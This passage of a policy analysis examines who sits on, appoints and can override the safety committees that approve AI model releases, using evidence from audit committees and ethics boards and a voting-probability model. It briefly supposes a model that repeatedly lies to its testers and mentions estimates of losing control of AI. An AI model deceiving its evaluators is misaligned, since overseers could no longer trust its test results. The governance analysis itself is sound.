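The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), under which the state did not object to OpenAI's restructuring, includes several measures meant to limit the problem. Paragraph 8 provides for a clause in OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation that allows its directors to consider only the mission when they deal with safety and security, and not "the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". The clause also covers the SSC's decisions. A director who wants to delay a release can cite it if shareholders complain about lost profits. But nobody can observe a director's motives, and OpenAI's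 mission, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, is so broad that a director could sincerely believe that releasing a model quickly would serve it.

Under paragraph 10, the SSC's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group. Paragraph 14 required that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director serve only on the Foundation's board. Paragraph 15 requires most of OpenAI Group's directors to be independent. Employees and managers do not count as independent, nor does anyone with a relationship that could compromise their judgement, but the board itself decides who has such a relationship. Before 1999, American stock exchanges gave boards similar discretion in judging the independence of audit committee members.

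Under paragraph 16 of the memorandum, OpenAI Group's audit, pay and nominating committees must consist solely of independent directors. For the SSC, the memorandum sets a condition of this kind only for the chair. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, partly from OpenAI Group's own chief compliance officer.

Even if a director stays off OpenAI Group's board, the Foundation they serve still has a financial interest in the company. At the restructuring, the Foundation held 26% of OpenAI Group, worth about $130 billion. If holding back a model lowered the company's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose $1.3 billion on paper that it could have spent on curing disease and its other causes. This is an indirect financial conflict like those Klitzman found in hospitals, and it affects Kolter and Christiano too. Under paragraph 8, they must ignore the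 Foundation's financial interest because the Foundation is a stockholder.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano's appointment on September 9, 2026. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. An audit committee could have accepted him despite his past employment, since he left well over three years ago. The Foundation gave the dates of his employment but didn't say whether he kept a financial interest in the company.

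Christiano also advises the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. In that job he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations, including those of other companies' models. The government can keep him as an adviser because it has other work for him, but it loses an experienced evaluator.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. His rough estimate of that risk is 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three years. His years at OpenAI don't seem to have made him complacent. An executive might instead suspect him of bias against the industry, much as some IRB members complained of hostility to industry. Christiano says outsiders should judge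 AI developers by behaviour and results they can verify.

There is some doubt whether his appointment satisfied paragraph 14. The memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" to serve only on the Foundation's board. OpenAI had written that a second Foundation director would "transition" to that role, which suggested that an existing director would give up a seat at OpenAI Group. Instead the Foundation recruited a newcomer, and nobody gave up a seat. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a scorecard by critics of the company's governance, accepts that the appointment met the requirement, "but just barely".

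### Directors' outside interests

Some of the scorecard's other complaints are about what directors own outside OpenAI. Most rely on evidence from *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. About two months after signing the memorandum, OpenAI agreed to a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, in which Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares. OpenAI was also in talks to buy electricity from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman had a stake worth about $1.7 billion. According to the scorecard, Altman's stakes in companies that do business with OpenAI total more than $2 billion, and press reports of a court filing in May 2026 gave the same figure. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, runs Sierra, an AI startup that is a business partner of OpenAI.

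Altman, Brockman and Taylor are not on the SSC, so their interests don't affect its votes directly, but D'Angelo's do. As a supplier with such a large contract, Cerebras benefits when OpenAI grows. Quora has also sold access to OpenAI's models through its chatbot app, Poe, which made D'Angelo the head of one of OpenAI's customers. But the scorecard doesn't give the size of his stake in Cerebras, and a signed contract may pay the same whether or not one model is late. The claim is a reason to ask for the figures, but it doesn't show that he has favoured a release. The federal ban on fees for audit committee members would not cover a small shareholding in a supplier.

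More of these figures may become public, since OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026. Chang (2026), in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*, expects closer scrutiny of OpenAI's dealings with companies in which its insiders have an interest.

### Reviewers who own shares

Employees who review releases usually own part of the company. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of company leaders, and current and former employees hold some of OpenAI Group's shares. Altman, who makes or delegates the final decision, says he has no direct stake. He confirmed in court that he has an indirect one through Y Combinator, a startup investor he used to run, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

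Anthropic's first two Responsible Scaling Officers, Sam McCandlish and then, from October 2024, Jared Kaplan, were both co-founders. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* that, according to the company's filing for a stock market listing, its seven co-founders each hold about 240 million shares, worth about $14 billion. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 1%, each would lose $140 million on paper. They have promised to give away most of their wealth, so charities would bear much of the loss, but the co-founders may still care about that.

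Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with a say in who sits on its board. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Google DeepMind's arrangement is similar. In 2025 it said that its chief operating officer co-chaired its Responsibility and Safety Council and that its co-founder Shane Legg led a council on the safety of artificial general intelligence. Its parent company, Alphabet, commonly pays senior staff partly in shares. A single model probably affects the value of those shares less than it affects the value of Anthropic's, because Alphabet also earns money from search and advertising.

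Owning shares might make a reviewer more careful, because a serious accident could ruin the developer, but shareholders have less reason for caution than the public does. Klein found much lower abnormal accruals at the few companies where a large shareholder sat on the audit committee. Misleading accounts cheat shareholders, however, so those directors were protecting their own money. A dangerous AI model could mostly harm people who own no shares, while the shareholders collect the profits if nothing goes wrong.

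### The small pool of experts

Experts often move between developers, evaluators and government. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Their letter to the SSC, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their careers. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

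In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo as one of four outside organisations that would assess the company's models and safeguards from the inside. METR, another of the four, began as a project of Christiano's Alignment Research Center. OpenAI's terms for the assessors include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

The argument for tolerating ties is that committees need members with industry experience. Policy & Medicine's *Conflict of Interest Reporting Improves Among IRB Members* (2015) argues that people who oversee clinical trials should have run some themselves, often for a company, and that an interest is not always a conflict. Campbell's team partly agreed. They welcomed the fall in payments for speaking and attending conferences, but were encouraged that company funding for members' research had not fallen, because they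 thought such ties could be useful. An AI developer could also treat some ties as more serious than others. An employee with unsold shares may gain much more from a release than someone who left the company years ago and sold theirs.

The main argument against allowing ties is that nobody, including the member who has one, can reliably see its influence. Klitzman's interviewees noted that conflicts can be unconscious. A member who hopes for a job or a grant from the developer has nothing to declare yet, and in a field this small many members might reasonably hope for one. If most members have worked together before, they may also share blind spots.

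The IRB rule offers a partial solution because it lets a conflicted expert answer the board's questions without voting. A developer's engineers could do the same for a committee of outsiders. But the outsiders would still have to know what to ask and recognise a poor answer. Many of the Canadian audit committee members whom Malsch and Couchoux interviewed doubted that they could do this even when reviewing financial accounts. At least some voting members would therefore need to understand how developers train and test models. For those seats, a former employee who no longer holds shares in the developer or receives fees from it is probably a better choice than a current employee or an outsider who can't follow the evidence.

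## Who appoints, pays and removes the members

A former employee with no shares in a developer and no fees from it would satisfy most written criteria for independence, but may still depend on the chief executive to get and keep a seat on the review body. An executive who suggests candidates can leave out anyone known for objecting. When a term runs out, the executive can decline to renew it, and a member who wants another term knows this during every difficult vote. A member who needs the fee for serving has a similar reason to go along with the executive. An executive who can't dismiss a member may still be able to make the job so unpleasant that the member resigns.

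Law and listing rules deal with part of this problem by keeping American chief executives off the committee that nominates directors, but the executives still influence appointments. *CEO power and the strategic selection of accounting financial experts* (Bedford, Ghannam and colleagues, 2023) cites two sets of interviews held after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. In one, 73% of directors said that chief executives influence the choice of audit committee members. In the other, 53% said that chief executives have significant influence on the nomination of new directors.

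### Directors who arrive after the chief executive

Outsiders can rarely find out who first suggested a director, but they can look up when the director joined. Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014), in *Co-opted Boards*, call directors co-opted if they joined after the current chief executive took office, and measure two fractions:

co-option = directors who joined after the chief executive ÷ all directors

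non-co-opted independence = independent directors who joined before the chief executive ÷ all directors

Suppose a board has ten directors, eight of them formally independent, and five of those eight joined under the current chief executive. The board is 80% independent by the usual count, but only 30% if the five are excluded from the independent directors. Coles and colleagues found that the second figure better explained how well boards monitored management. As the share of directors who had joined under the chief executive rose, the chief executive's job depended less on the company's performance, and pay went up without becoming more closely tied to results.

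Cassell, Myers and colleagues (2018), in *The Monitoring Effectiveness of Co-opted Audit Committees*, found that companies where more of the audit committee had joined under the current chief executive had more misstatements in their accounts. They also had larger abnormal accruals, the sign of manipulated earnings that Klein also used. *Director Connectedness* (2018) found that independent audit committee members with good professional connections improved financial reporting only if they were not co-opted. Shakri, Chung and Ryu, in *Between the lines*, report that accounting controversies are more frequent at American companies with more co-opted directors.

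Co-option is a crude measure because it rises automatically the longer a chief executive stays, and it counts a director the chief executive opposed the same as an old ally. Some studies therefore look at the chief executive's part in selecting directors. *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members* examined companies where the chief executive sat on the nominating committee or where there was no such committee. These companies appointed fewer independent outsiders and more directors with conflicts of interest. Their share prices also reacted less favourably when they did appoint an independent director, which suggests that investors doubted the director's independence.

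*CEO Involvement in Selecting Board Members, Audit Committee Effectiveness, and Restatements* (Carcello, Neal and colleagues, 2011) found that independent and expert audit committees were associated with fewer restatements only where the chief executive had no part in choosing directors. Formal independence therefore seems to lose most of its measured benefit when the chief executive helps choose the members. Even that benefit is uncertain, because Kim and Klein found no improvement when the 1999 rule forced companies to make their committees fully independent. One possible reason is that the rule changed who could serve on the committees without changing who chose the members.

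### Friends and powerful executives

In *The audit committee*, Bruynseels and Cardinaels (2014) studied American listed companies from 2004 to 2008, when the law already required every audit committee member to be independent. They used a commercial database of business leaders' careers and memberships to find three kinds of tie between members and the chief executive: a shared employer or board, a shared university, and a shared club, charity or other leisure activity. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Study Says Many CEOs are Too Friendly with Audit Committees* (2014), the sample was about 2,000 companies. At almost 40% of them, committee members had social ties to the chief executive, and these members made up nearly half the committee on average.

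Work and university ties had no significant effect on their own. Ties through clubs and charities, which Bruynseels and Cardinaels treat as friendships, were associated with larger abnormal accruals and lower spending on the outside auditor. Auditors of companies with these ties were also less likely to warn that a struggling company might fail or to report internal control weaknesses.

The difference between colleagues and friends is useful to AI developers because their potential reviewers have often worked together. If the result also holds for these reviewers, a shared former employer is less of a concern than a friendship. In a small field, though, colleagues may also be friends, and a database of club memberships would miss most friendships among AI researchers.

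A committee may be ineffective against a dominant chief executive even if someone else appointed its members. Lisic, Neal and colleagues (2016), in *CEO Power, Internal Control Quality, and Audit Committee Effectiveness*, combined ten characteristics of chief executives into an index of power. Every company in their sample had a fully independent audit committee, so they tested whether the committee's financial expertise still helped under a powerful executive. When the chief executive had little power, companies whose committees had more financial expertise had fewer weaknesses in their internal controls. This relationship weakened steadily as the executive's power grew, and disappeared at a high enough level. Lisic and colleagues report that the executive's involvement in selecting directors did not explain this.

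These two studies are hard to compare. Lisic and colleagues take few control weaknesses as a sign of good oversight, while Bruynseels and Cardinaels take few *reported* weaknesses as a sign that the auditor kept quiet. Both readings are reasonable, and the public record often doesn't show which is right. The friendship result is less exposed to this problem because it also appears in accruals, audit spending and warnings of failure.

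Bedford and colleagues found that companies with powerful chief executives were also less likely to appoint accounting experts to their audit committees. They used 21,039 annual observations of American companies from 2006 to 2017. In an average year, a company had about a 13% chance of appointing such an expert. That chance was 23% lower, or about three percentage points, with a fairly strong chief executive (the 75th percentile of power) than with a fairly weak one (the 25th). Among companies that did have accounting experts, those with powerful chief executives were less likely to have one who was experienced, high-status and without social ties to the executive, and less likely to make such a person chair.

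Bedford and colleagues found no sign that experts were simply avoiding domineering executives. They reasoned that experts who did so should make exceptions for reputable companies, leave more often, or demand higher pay, and the data showed none of these. Social ties between the chief executive and the nominating committee were an important part of the effect, so keeping the executive off that committee apparently wasn't enough.

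### Ethics boards that sponsors hire

Some IRBs are commercial firms outside any university or hospital. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, calls them independent because they are not affiliated with an organisation that conducts or sponsors research. But the company sponsoring a study chooses the board and pays its fee, and can take its next study to another board.

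In 2008 and 2009, GAO investigators tested the system by inventing a medical device company. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how they wrote a deliberately vague plan to test a fictitious surgical product on women. The product matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in federal guidance. The investigators forged a researcher's medical licence and career history and sent the plan to three real commercial boards.

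One board unanimously approved the plan after minor edits and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told the board that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had already cleared the device for sale. Nobody there checked, although the agency's public database listed no such clearance. The second board asked for the results of animal tests that the plan mentioned, and an employee later called the plan "junk". The third unanimously rejected the plan, and a member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

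ProPublica's *Reports Show Weaknesses in Oversight of Clinical Trials* identified the approving board as Coast IRB, of Colorado. Coast said it had been mistaken "despite the best of intentions". It agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or allow new subjects into ongoing ones, and it later closed.

The case shows that a commercial board can fail badly, but two of the three boards had the same reason to please a customer and still did their job. Three boards are too few to estimate how common such failures are, and the investigators chose these three because they required little initial paperwork. The investigators did not test any university boards, so the experiment can't show that commercial boards are worse.

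The investigators also set up a fake ethics board, with a mailbox for an office, and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company applied for permission to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery, and five others enquired. A board that competes for customers who want fast approval has a reason to be quick, even though careful review takes time. Wanting speed is legitimate, and these companies may not have been looking for a lax review.

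### Private owners and missing measures

Commercial boards reviewed 25% of FDA-regulated research on investigational drugs in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). They made up only 2% of American boards, according to Mad in America's *Investigation Spotlights Rise of For-Profit Ethics Boards in Research*, and two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, did about 92% of the commercial boards' drug reviews in 2021. These two companies therefore reviewed about 44% of all FDA-regulated research on investigational drugs that year (0.48 × 0.92).

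Part of the growth came from a federal policy that, since 2020, has required federally supported studies involving several institutions to use a single board. Commercial boards have more experience with that work. Their defenders can also point out that universities have their own interest in seeing studies approved. A commercial board's members are less likely to know the investigators, so they avoid the "locker room" atmosphere that worried one of Klitzman's interviewees.

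Nobody has established which type protects research subjects better. GAO found that neither of the two federal agencies that oversee the boards had assessed how effective their reviews were, partly because no validated measure exists. The agencies also inspect few boards. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, and at that rate it would take about 17 years to inspect each of the roughly 2,300 boards in the United States once. The other agency aimed for three or four routine inspections a year.

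In a July 2026 policy brief, *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures argues that private equity ownership can create conflicts of interest that affect reviews. In a 2020 article, the ethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch and the physician Stephen Rosenfeld found problems with all types of board, especially those owned by private equity. Penn Medicine reports that they proposed nonprofit boards separate from research institutions. Such boards would have no owners demanding a profit, but someone would still have to pay them.

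An AI developer has more leverage over its review body than a drug company has over a commercial IRB. If one sponsor provides 2% of a board's income, the board can refuse that sponsor's study and stay in business. A developer's committee has only one client, which provides all of its money and cases.

### Who chooses OpenAI's committee

The OpenAI Foundation has the sole right to appoint the directors of OpenAI Group, through special shares it holds. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, it must give the state 21 days' notice before agreeing to give up that right. The Foundation can also dismiss directors. Two-thirds of the other investors can vote a director out too, but they can't choose the replacement, according to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, a November 2025 podcast interview with Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and critic of the company's restructuring plans.

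The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, has the formal power to appoint the board of OpenAI Group, the business. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on that board, so most of the people making the appointments are appointing themselves.

The memorandum restricts who can chair the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), but has no provisions on how its members are chosen, how long they serve or who can remove them. Boards normally settle these matters by majority vote. If the Foundation does so, the nine directors with seats on both boards, including Altman, could replace the committee's members over the objections of Kolter and Christiano. The Foundation must tell the attorney general in advance about material changes to the committee's authority, but the memorandum doesn't require this for changes to its membership.

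The committee does poorly on the co-option measure. Altman became chief executive in 2019, and only D'Angelo, of the committee's probable five members, was already a director then. The other four, or 80%, joined later and so count as co-opted. The measure is a weak guide to individual members, however, since Christiano is co-opted but openly critical of the industry, while D'Angelo has the most visible business ties.

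Management seems to have little influence over the committee through fees, because 80,000 Hours described its members in late 2025 as part-time volunteers with no permanent staff. Whitmer worried more about whether they would have the courage to hold back a product worth billions of dollars if the company and its investors pressed them to release it.

### The directors who dismissed Sam Altman

In November 2023, four of the six members of OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. The four were the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, the policy researcher Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and D'Angelo. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave few details. Under the nonprofit's rules, no investor or employee could overturn the decision.

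Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars and supplied the company's computing power, offered them jobs. The crisis also put at risk a planned share sale from which many employees stood to make money. Sutskever changed sides and signed the letter. Altman returned as chief executive less than a week after his dismissal. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024, and Sutskever left the company two months later.

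The four directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and Toner and McCauley held no shares in the company. The staff and Microsoft had no vote, but together they could leave the directors in charge of a company with almost no employees. Longer terms or better protection from dismissal would not have changed that. In the three-step test, the directors voted to act, but their decision did not last.

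Staff would find it much easier to accept a review body delaying one model than a board dismissing a popular chief executive, so a delay might not provoke a revolt. The directors also made it easy for employees to side with Altman by not explaining their decision. Still, anyone who now joins the SSC knows that Altman returned and that most of the directors who dismissed him left the board.

### Anthropic's trust and executives who pick their reviewers

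Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to let people outside the company choose some of its directors. As Anthropic described it in 2023, the trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove those directors, whose number grows in stages to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so an executive can't refuse to renew a trustee. Christiano was one of the first five trustees and left in 2024 to work for the US government. The trust elected the software executive Jay Kreps to the board that year and Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025.

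A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent, which limits its independence. The trust also influences releases only indirectly, by electing directors who oversee the chief executive. The Responsible Scaling Officer is a member of the company's own staff. The first two people to hold that post were co-founders with shares worth billions, so they didn't need the salary and were unusually hard to pressure through pay.

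Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group are more dependent because their terms last only a year. A member who recommends against a launch may need to be reappointed within a year by the executives who wanted the launch. The member's salary and promotion also depend on the company, regardless of renewal.

### Rules that would reduce dependence

Nomination by outsiders has the most evidence behind it. The studies of co-option and of chief executives' involvement in selection reach similar conclusions by different methods, although they all compare companies that chose their own arrangements. Bedford and colleagues' results indicate that the nominators must also have no social ties to the chief executive. A developer could let a trust like Anthropic's choose the members, or let the review body choose its own new members, as Schuett and colleagues suggested. A body that chooses its own members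 may, however, pick people who overlook the same problems it does.

Direct evidence also supports asking candidates about friendships with executives. Bruynseels wanted regulators to make companies publish such ties. Disclosure would take little effort, and the developer wouldn't have to exclude former colleagues, whose work ties alone did no measurable harm in the audit committee study.

The case for fixed terms rests mainly on argument, because none of these studies compared members on long terms with members on short ones. Members who need reappointment every year have a reason to please whoever decides on it, and a single non-renewable term of, say, five years would remove that reason. Long terms would also leave some members in place when a new chief executive arrives, and the co-option studies indirectly support that. But a member might start trying to please a future employer near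 the end of a term, and expertise in AI can go out of date in five years.

Another rule would allow members to be removed only for cause, such as misconduct, long absence or a new conflict of interest. The case for it also rests on argument rather than evidence. The rule would stop a board from replacing its safety committee over an unwelcome vote, as long as someone other than the executives decides whether there is cause. It can't stop members from resigning under pressure, as the directors did in 2023.

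The evidence on pay is mixed. A fixed fee that doesn't depend on the share price removes an obvious reason to favour a release. Klein's result for large shareholders suggests the opposite, but it probably does not apply well to a committee that has to protect the public. Paying several years in advance through a trust, as Meta does for its Oversight Board, would also keep the developer from cutting the budget after the committee refuses a release.

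A simpler measure would extend the notice that the OpenAI Foundation already owes the attorney general, so that the Foundation also had to report any removal or non-renewal of an SSC member and give the reasons. No study has tested such a rule, but it would make it harder to replace a member quietly, and the company would keep control over who serves.

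## The power to stop a release

Members who can't be removed still have little influence if executives can release a model whatever the members decide. American law gives institutional review boards (IRBs) an unusually strong power, a binding veto that management can't lawfully override. Officials at a university or hospital may refuse a study that the IRB has approved, perhaps because it costs too much, but they may not approve one that the IRB has refused.

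An IRB can also stop a study that is already under way. The federal regulations let it suspend or end approval if investigators break its conditions or subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. For riskier studies, approval lasts at most a year. If the board hasn't renewed it by then, the investigators must stop, unless stopping would hurt people already taking part.

The regulations make refusing a study harder than approving one. A single experienced member can approve some low-risk studies, but only the full board can refuse a study, and it must give the investigator written reasons and a chance to reply.

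The veto binds the institution, but a company that uses commercial boards can take a refused study to another board. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered making companies disclose earlier reviews but dropped the idea in 2006.

### How often ethics boards refuse

IRBs rarely refuse a study outright. No federal agency publishes a national refusal rate, but a survey that Bradford Gray and colleagues published in 1978 found that boards rejected very few proposals. They asked for changes or more information in roughly half of cases, most often about the consent form.

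A strict board can have a low refusal rate, so a low rate doesn't prove that the institution controls its board. Suppose two boards each review 200 studies a year, 20 of which would put subjects at unacceptable risk, and each board refuses one study, a rate of 0.5%. The strict board makes investigators lower the dose or add safety checks in 19 of the risky studies, and refuses the one that nobody can fix. The lax board corrects the wording of consent forms, refuses one of the 20 because its paperwork is disorganized, and approves the other 19 with their risks unchanged.

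Investigators also learn what a board will accept. If they fear it, they may drop their worst ideas before applying, so the strictest board could have the lowest refusal rate. An outsider would need to know which changes a board demanded to tell whether it was strict or lax, or test it with a bad proposal, as the Government Accountability Office did with its fictitious surgical product.

The number of models that an AI developer's committee has blocked is hard to interpret. A committee that has never blocked a model may have approved every one as submitted, or it may have had engineers fix each one before approving it.

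### OpenAI's approval right

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, the company's leadership decides whether to stop a release, and the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) provides oversight. The California Attorney General's memorandum, signed six months later, gives the committee much more power over releases.

Paragraph 9 of the memorandum provides for a contract between the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group that is to give the SSC "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a release, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". Executives therefore can't answer an objection by pointing out that the model passed every test. If a model scored below each threshold for hacking and biological weapons but repeatedly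 lied to its testers, the committee could still hold it back. The memorandum names only the committee as holding this power, whereas in 2024 the committee was to share its power to delay launches with the full board.

The scope of the approval right is uncertain because OpenAI hasn't published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and campaigners critical of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company hasn't publicly explained what counts as a "safety and security" matter. In September 2026 the *Preparedness Framework* still didn't mention the committee's power to halt a release, although OpenAI had said in August that it would revise the document.

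The contract binds OpenAI Group's managers, but the Foundation's board could still bypass it. If managers ignored a refusal, the Foundation would have to enforce the contract against a company that most of its directors also serve. A board can also normally take back a power it has delegated to a committee. The Foundation would have to notify the attorney general first but wouldn't need consent.

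### Anthropic's chief executive and safety officer

At Anthropic, executives make the final decision in most cases. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective July 8, requires a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models, the protections in place and the reasons for going ahead. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report and make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on any plans for development or deployment that depend on it. They "promptly" send their decision to the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

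An older version of the policy required the two executives to inform the board and the trust before a deployment. Neither version lets the board or the trust block an ordinary decision under the policy, although the board can dismiss the chief executive.

The policy's one exception is that the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis "plays a major role" in a decision to go ahead. This is Anthropic's term for the argument that releasing a risky model adds little danger because competitors' models already pose similar risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the first version to include Risk Reports, describes the condition as a decision "partly based" on such an assessment. Under the July wording, a decision based partly on competitors' risks needs approval only if those risks play a major role.

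This exception covers the argument a developer under commercial pressure is most likely to misuse. But the executives write the report, and the policy doesn't say who decides whether the argument played a major role. Executives who want to avoid a vote have a reason to claim instead that the model is safe in absolute terms, which may be less honest.

The Responsible Scaling Officer approves "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so the officer might be able to refuse one that the chief executive wants. The policy's governance section doesn't cover what happens when the two disagree, and a chief executive can usually appoint a different officer.

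According to Anthropic, the trust gained the power in April 2026 to request an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve or reject the reviewers. The reviewers publish their opinion but can't stop a release.

### Who can stop what

Most other developers have published less. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, as revised in September 2025, requires a corporate governance body to accept the safety case for a model that has reached a dangerous level of ability before the model's general release. The company's known councils are internal and led by executives. Meta's February 2025 framework left the release decision to a leadership team.

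The table compares these arrangements with an IRB's. "Binding" means that the company's own documents don't allow its managers to override a refusal.

| Who | Power | Force |
|---|---|---|
| IRB | Refuse or suspend a study | Binding by law |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | Recommend for or against release | Advisory |
| OpenAI's chief executive or a delegate | Decide on release | Overridable by the SSC or the board |
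| OpenAI's SSC | Approve, delay or halt a release | Binding by contract, but the Foundation's board can change its authority |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Approve decisions with the chief executive | Unclear if the two disagree |
| Anthropic's board and trust, usually | Receive the decision afterwards | No veto under the policy |
| Anthropic's board and trust, if competitors' risks play a major role | Approve or reject the Risk Report | Binding under the company's own policy |
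| Google DeepMind's councils | Accept or reject the safety case | Internal approval, possibly overridable by senior executives |
| Meta's leadership team | Decide on release | Management's own decision |

OpenAI's SSC has the strongest formal veto of any developer's committee in the table. But developers wrote most of these rules themselves and can change them, whereas a university can't change the federal regulations that bind it.

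### Kolter's testimony

The clearest public evidence that the SSC has used its power is the testimony of its chair, Zico Kolter, in *Musk v. Altman* in May 2026. He said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, also reported the two requests. Kolter added that on many other occasions the committee had asked for information or data before its final review, which had also delayed the model. He said there had been no pushback.

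Nobody has said publicly which two models the committee delayed, what worried it, or how long the delays lasted. Kolter's description would fit a delay of three days to finish a test or three months to rebuild a safeguard. It is also unclear whether OpenAI's executives could have refused. The word "request" suggests they could, because a committee with a right of approval can simply withhold it. But Kolter was answering questions aloud and may have chosen the word out of politeness.

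The lack of pushback is also ambiguous. Executives may accept that the committee has the last word, or the committee may have asked only for delays that executives could easily accept. Not For Private Gain takes the testimony to show that OpenAI complies with paragraph 11. That seems generous, because a delay that everyone accepts doesn't show that the committee could halt a release over the chief executive's objections.

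The delays caused by questions may be better evidence of influence. They suggest that models had to wait for the SSC's final review, which would mean the committee can slow a release without holding a vote. The delays resemble the changes that IRBs demand to studies, which are far more common than outright refusals.

Executives also held back models themselves in the second half of 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed development of Astra in August, and that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)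 to hold it back when something looks wrong". A willing chief executive may do this better than any committee, but can also end a voluntary pause. A review body's veto matters most when the executive is no longer willing to hold a model back.

### How many votes to stop a release

The voting rule can matter as much as who the members are. Suppose a committee has five members, and each independently votes to stop an unsafe release with probability 0.7. If stopping it takes a majority, the committee succeeds when three, four or five members vote to stop:

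10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

The numbers 10 and 5 are how many ways there are to choose three and four members, respectively, out of five. The committee stops 84% of unsafe releases, more than any one member would alone.

Now suppose two of the five members have ties to the developer and each votes to stop an unsafe release only 30% of the time, while the other three each do so 70% of the time. The probability that all three untied members vote to stop is 0.343, and their votes are enough. The probability that exactly two do is 0.441, and then at least one tied member must join them, which has a probability of 0.51. The probability that only one does is 0.189, and then both tied members must join, which has a probability of 0.09. The total is 0.343 + 0.225 + 0.017 = 0.585, so the committee now stops 58% of unsafe releases.

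Requiring fewer votes to block a release makes the committee much less sensitive to members' ties, but it also blocks safe models more often. The last column of this table assumes that each member, tied or not, objects to a safe release 10% of the time.

| Votes needed to stop a release | Unsafe releases stopped, no tied members | Unsafe releases stopped, two tied members | Safe releases blocked |
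|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Two of five | 97% | 88% | 8% |
| One of five | 99.8% | 98.7% | 41% |

If any one member can block a release, members' ties hardly matter, but the committee blocks two in five safe releases. Out of 20 planned releases, two of them unsafe, a committee without tied members would block about seven safe ones under this rule and almost none under majority rule. It would also stop about 0.3 more unsafe releases on average than under majority rule. Whether that is worth blocking the safe ones depends on how bad an unsafe release would be. The company might also abolish the committee if single members kept blocking safe releases.

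The trade-off between stopping unsafe models and blocking safe ones is easier to manage if a single member can only delay a release. If one member holds up a safe model for two weeks of extra tests, it still reaches the public. A committee could let any member demand such a delay but require two or three votes to refuse a release.

Three of the SSC's probable five members also sit on OpenAI Group's board. If that tie lowered each one's probability of voting to stop an unsafe release to 0.3, a majority vote would stop only 42% of unsafe releases. Nobody has measured the effect of such a tie, and these directors may be no more lenient than Kolter and Christiano. But the example shows how much less reliable a majority vote becomes when most members lean toward release.

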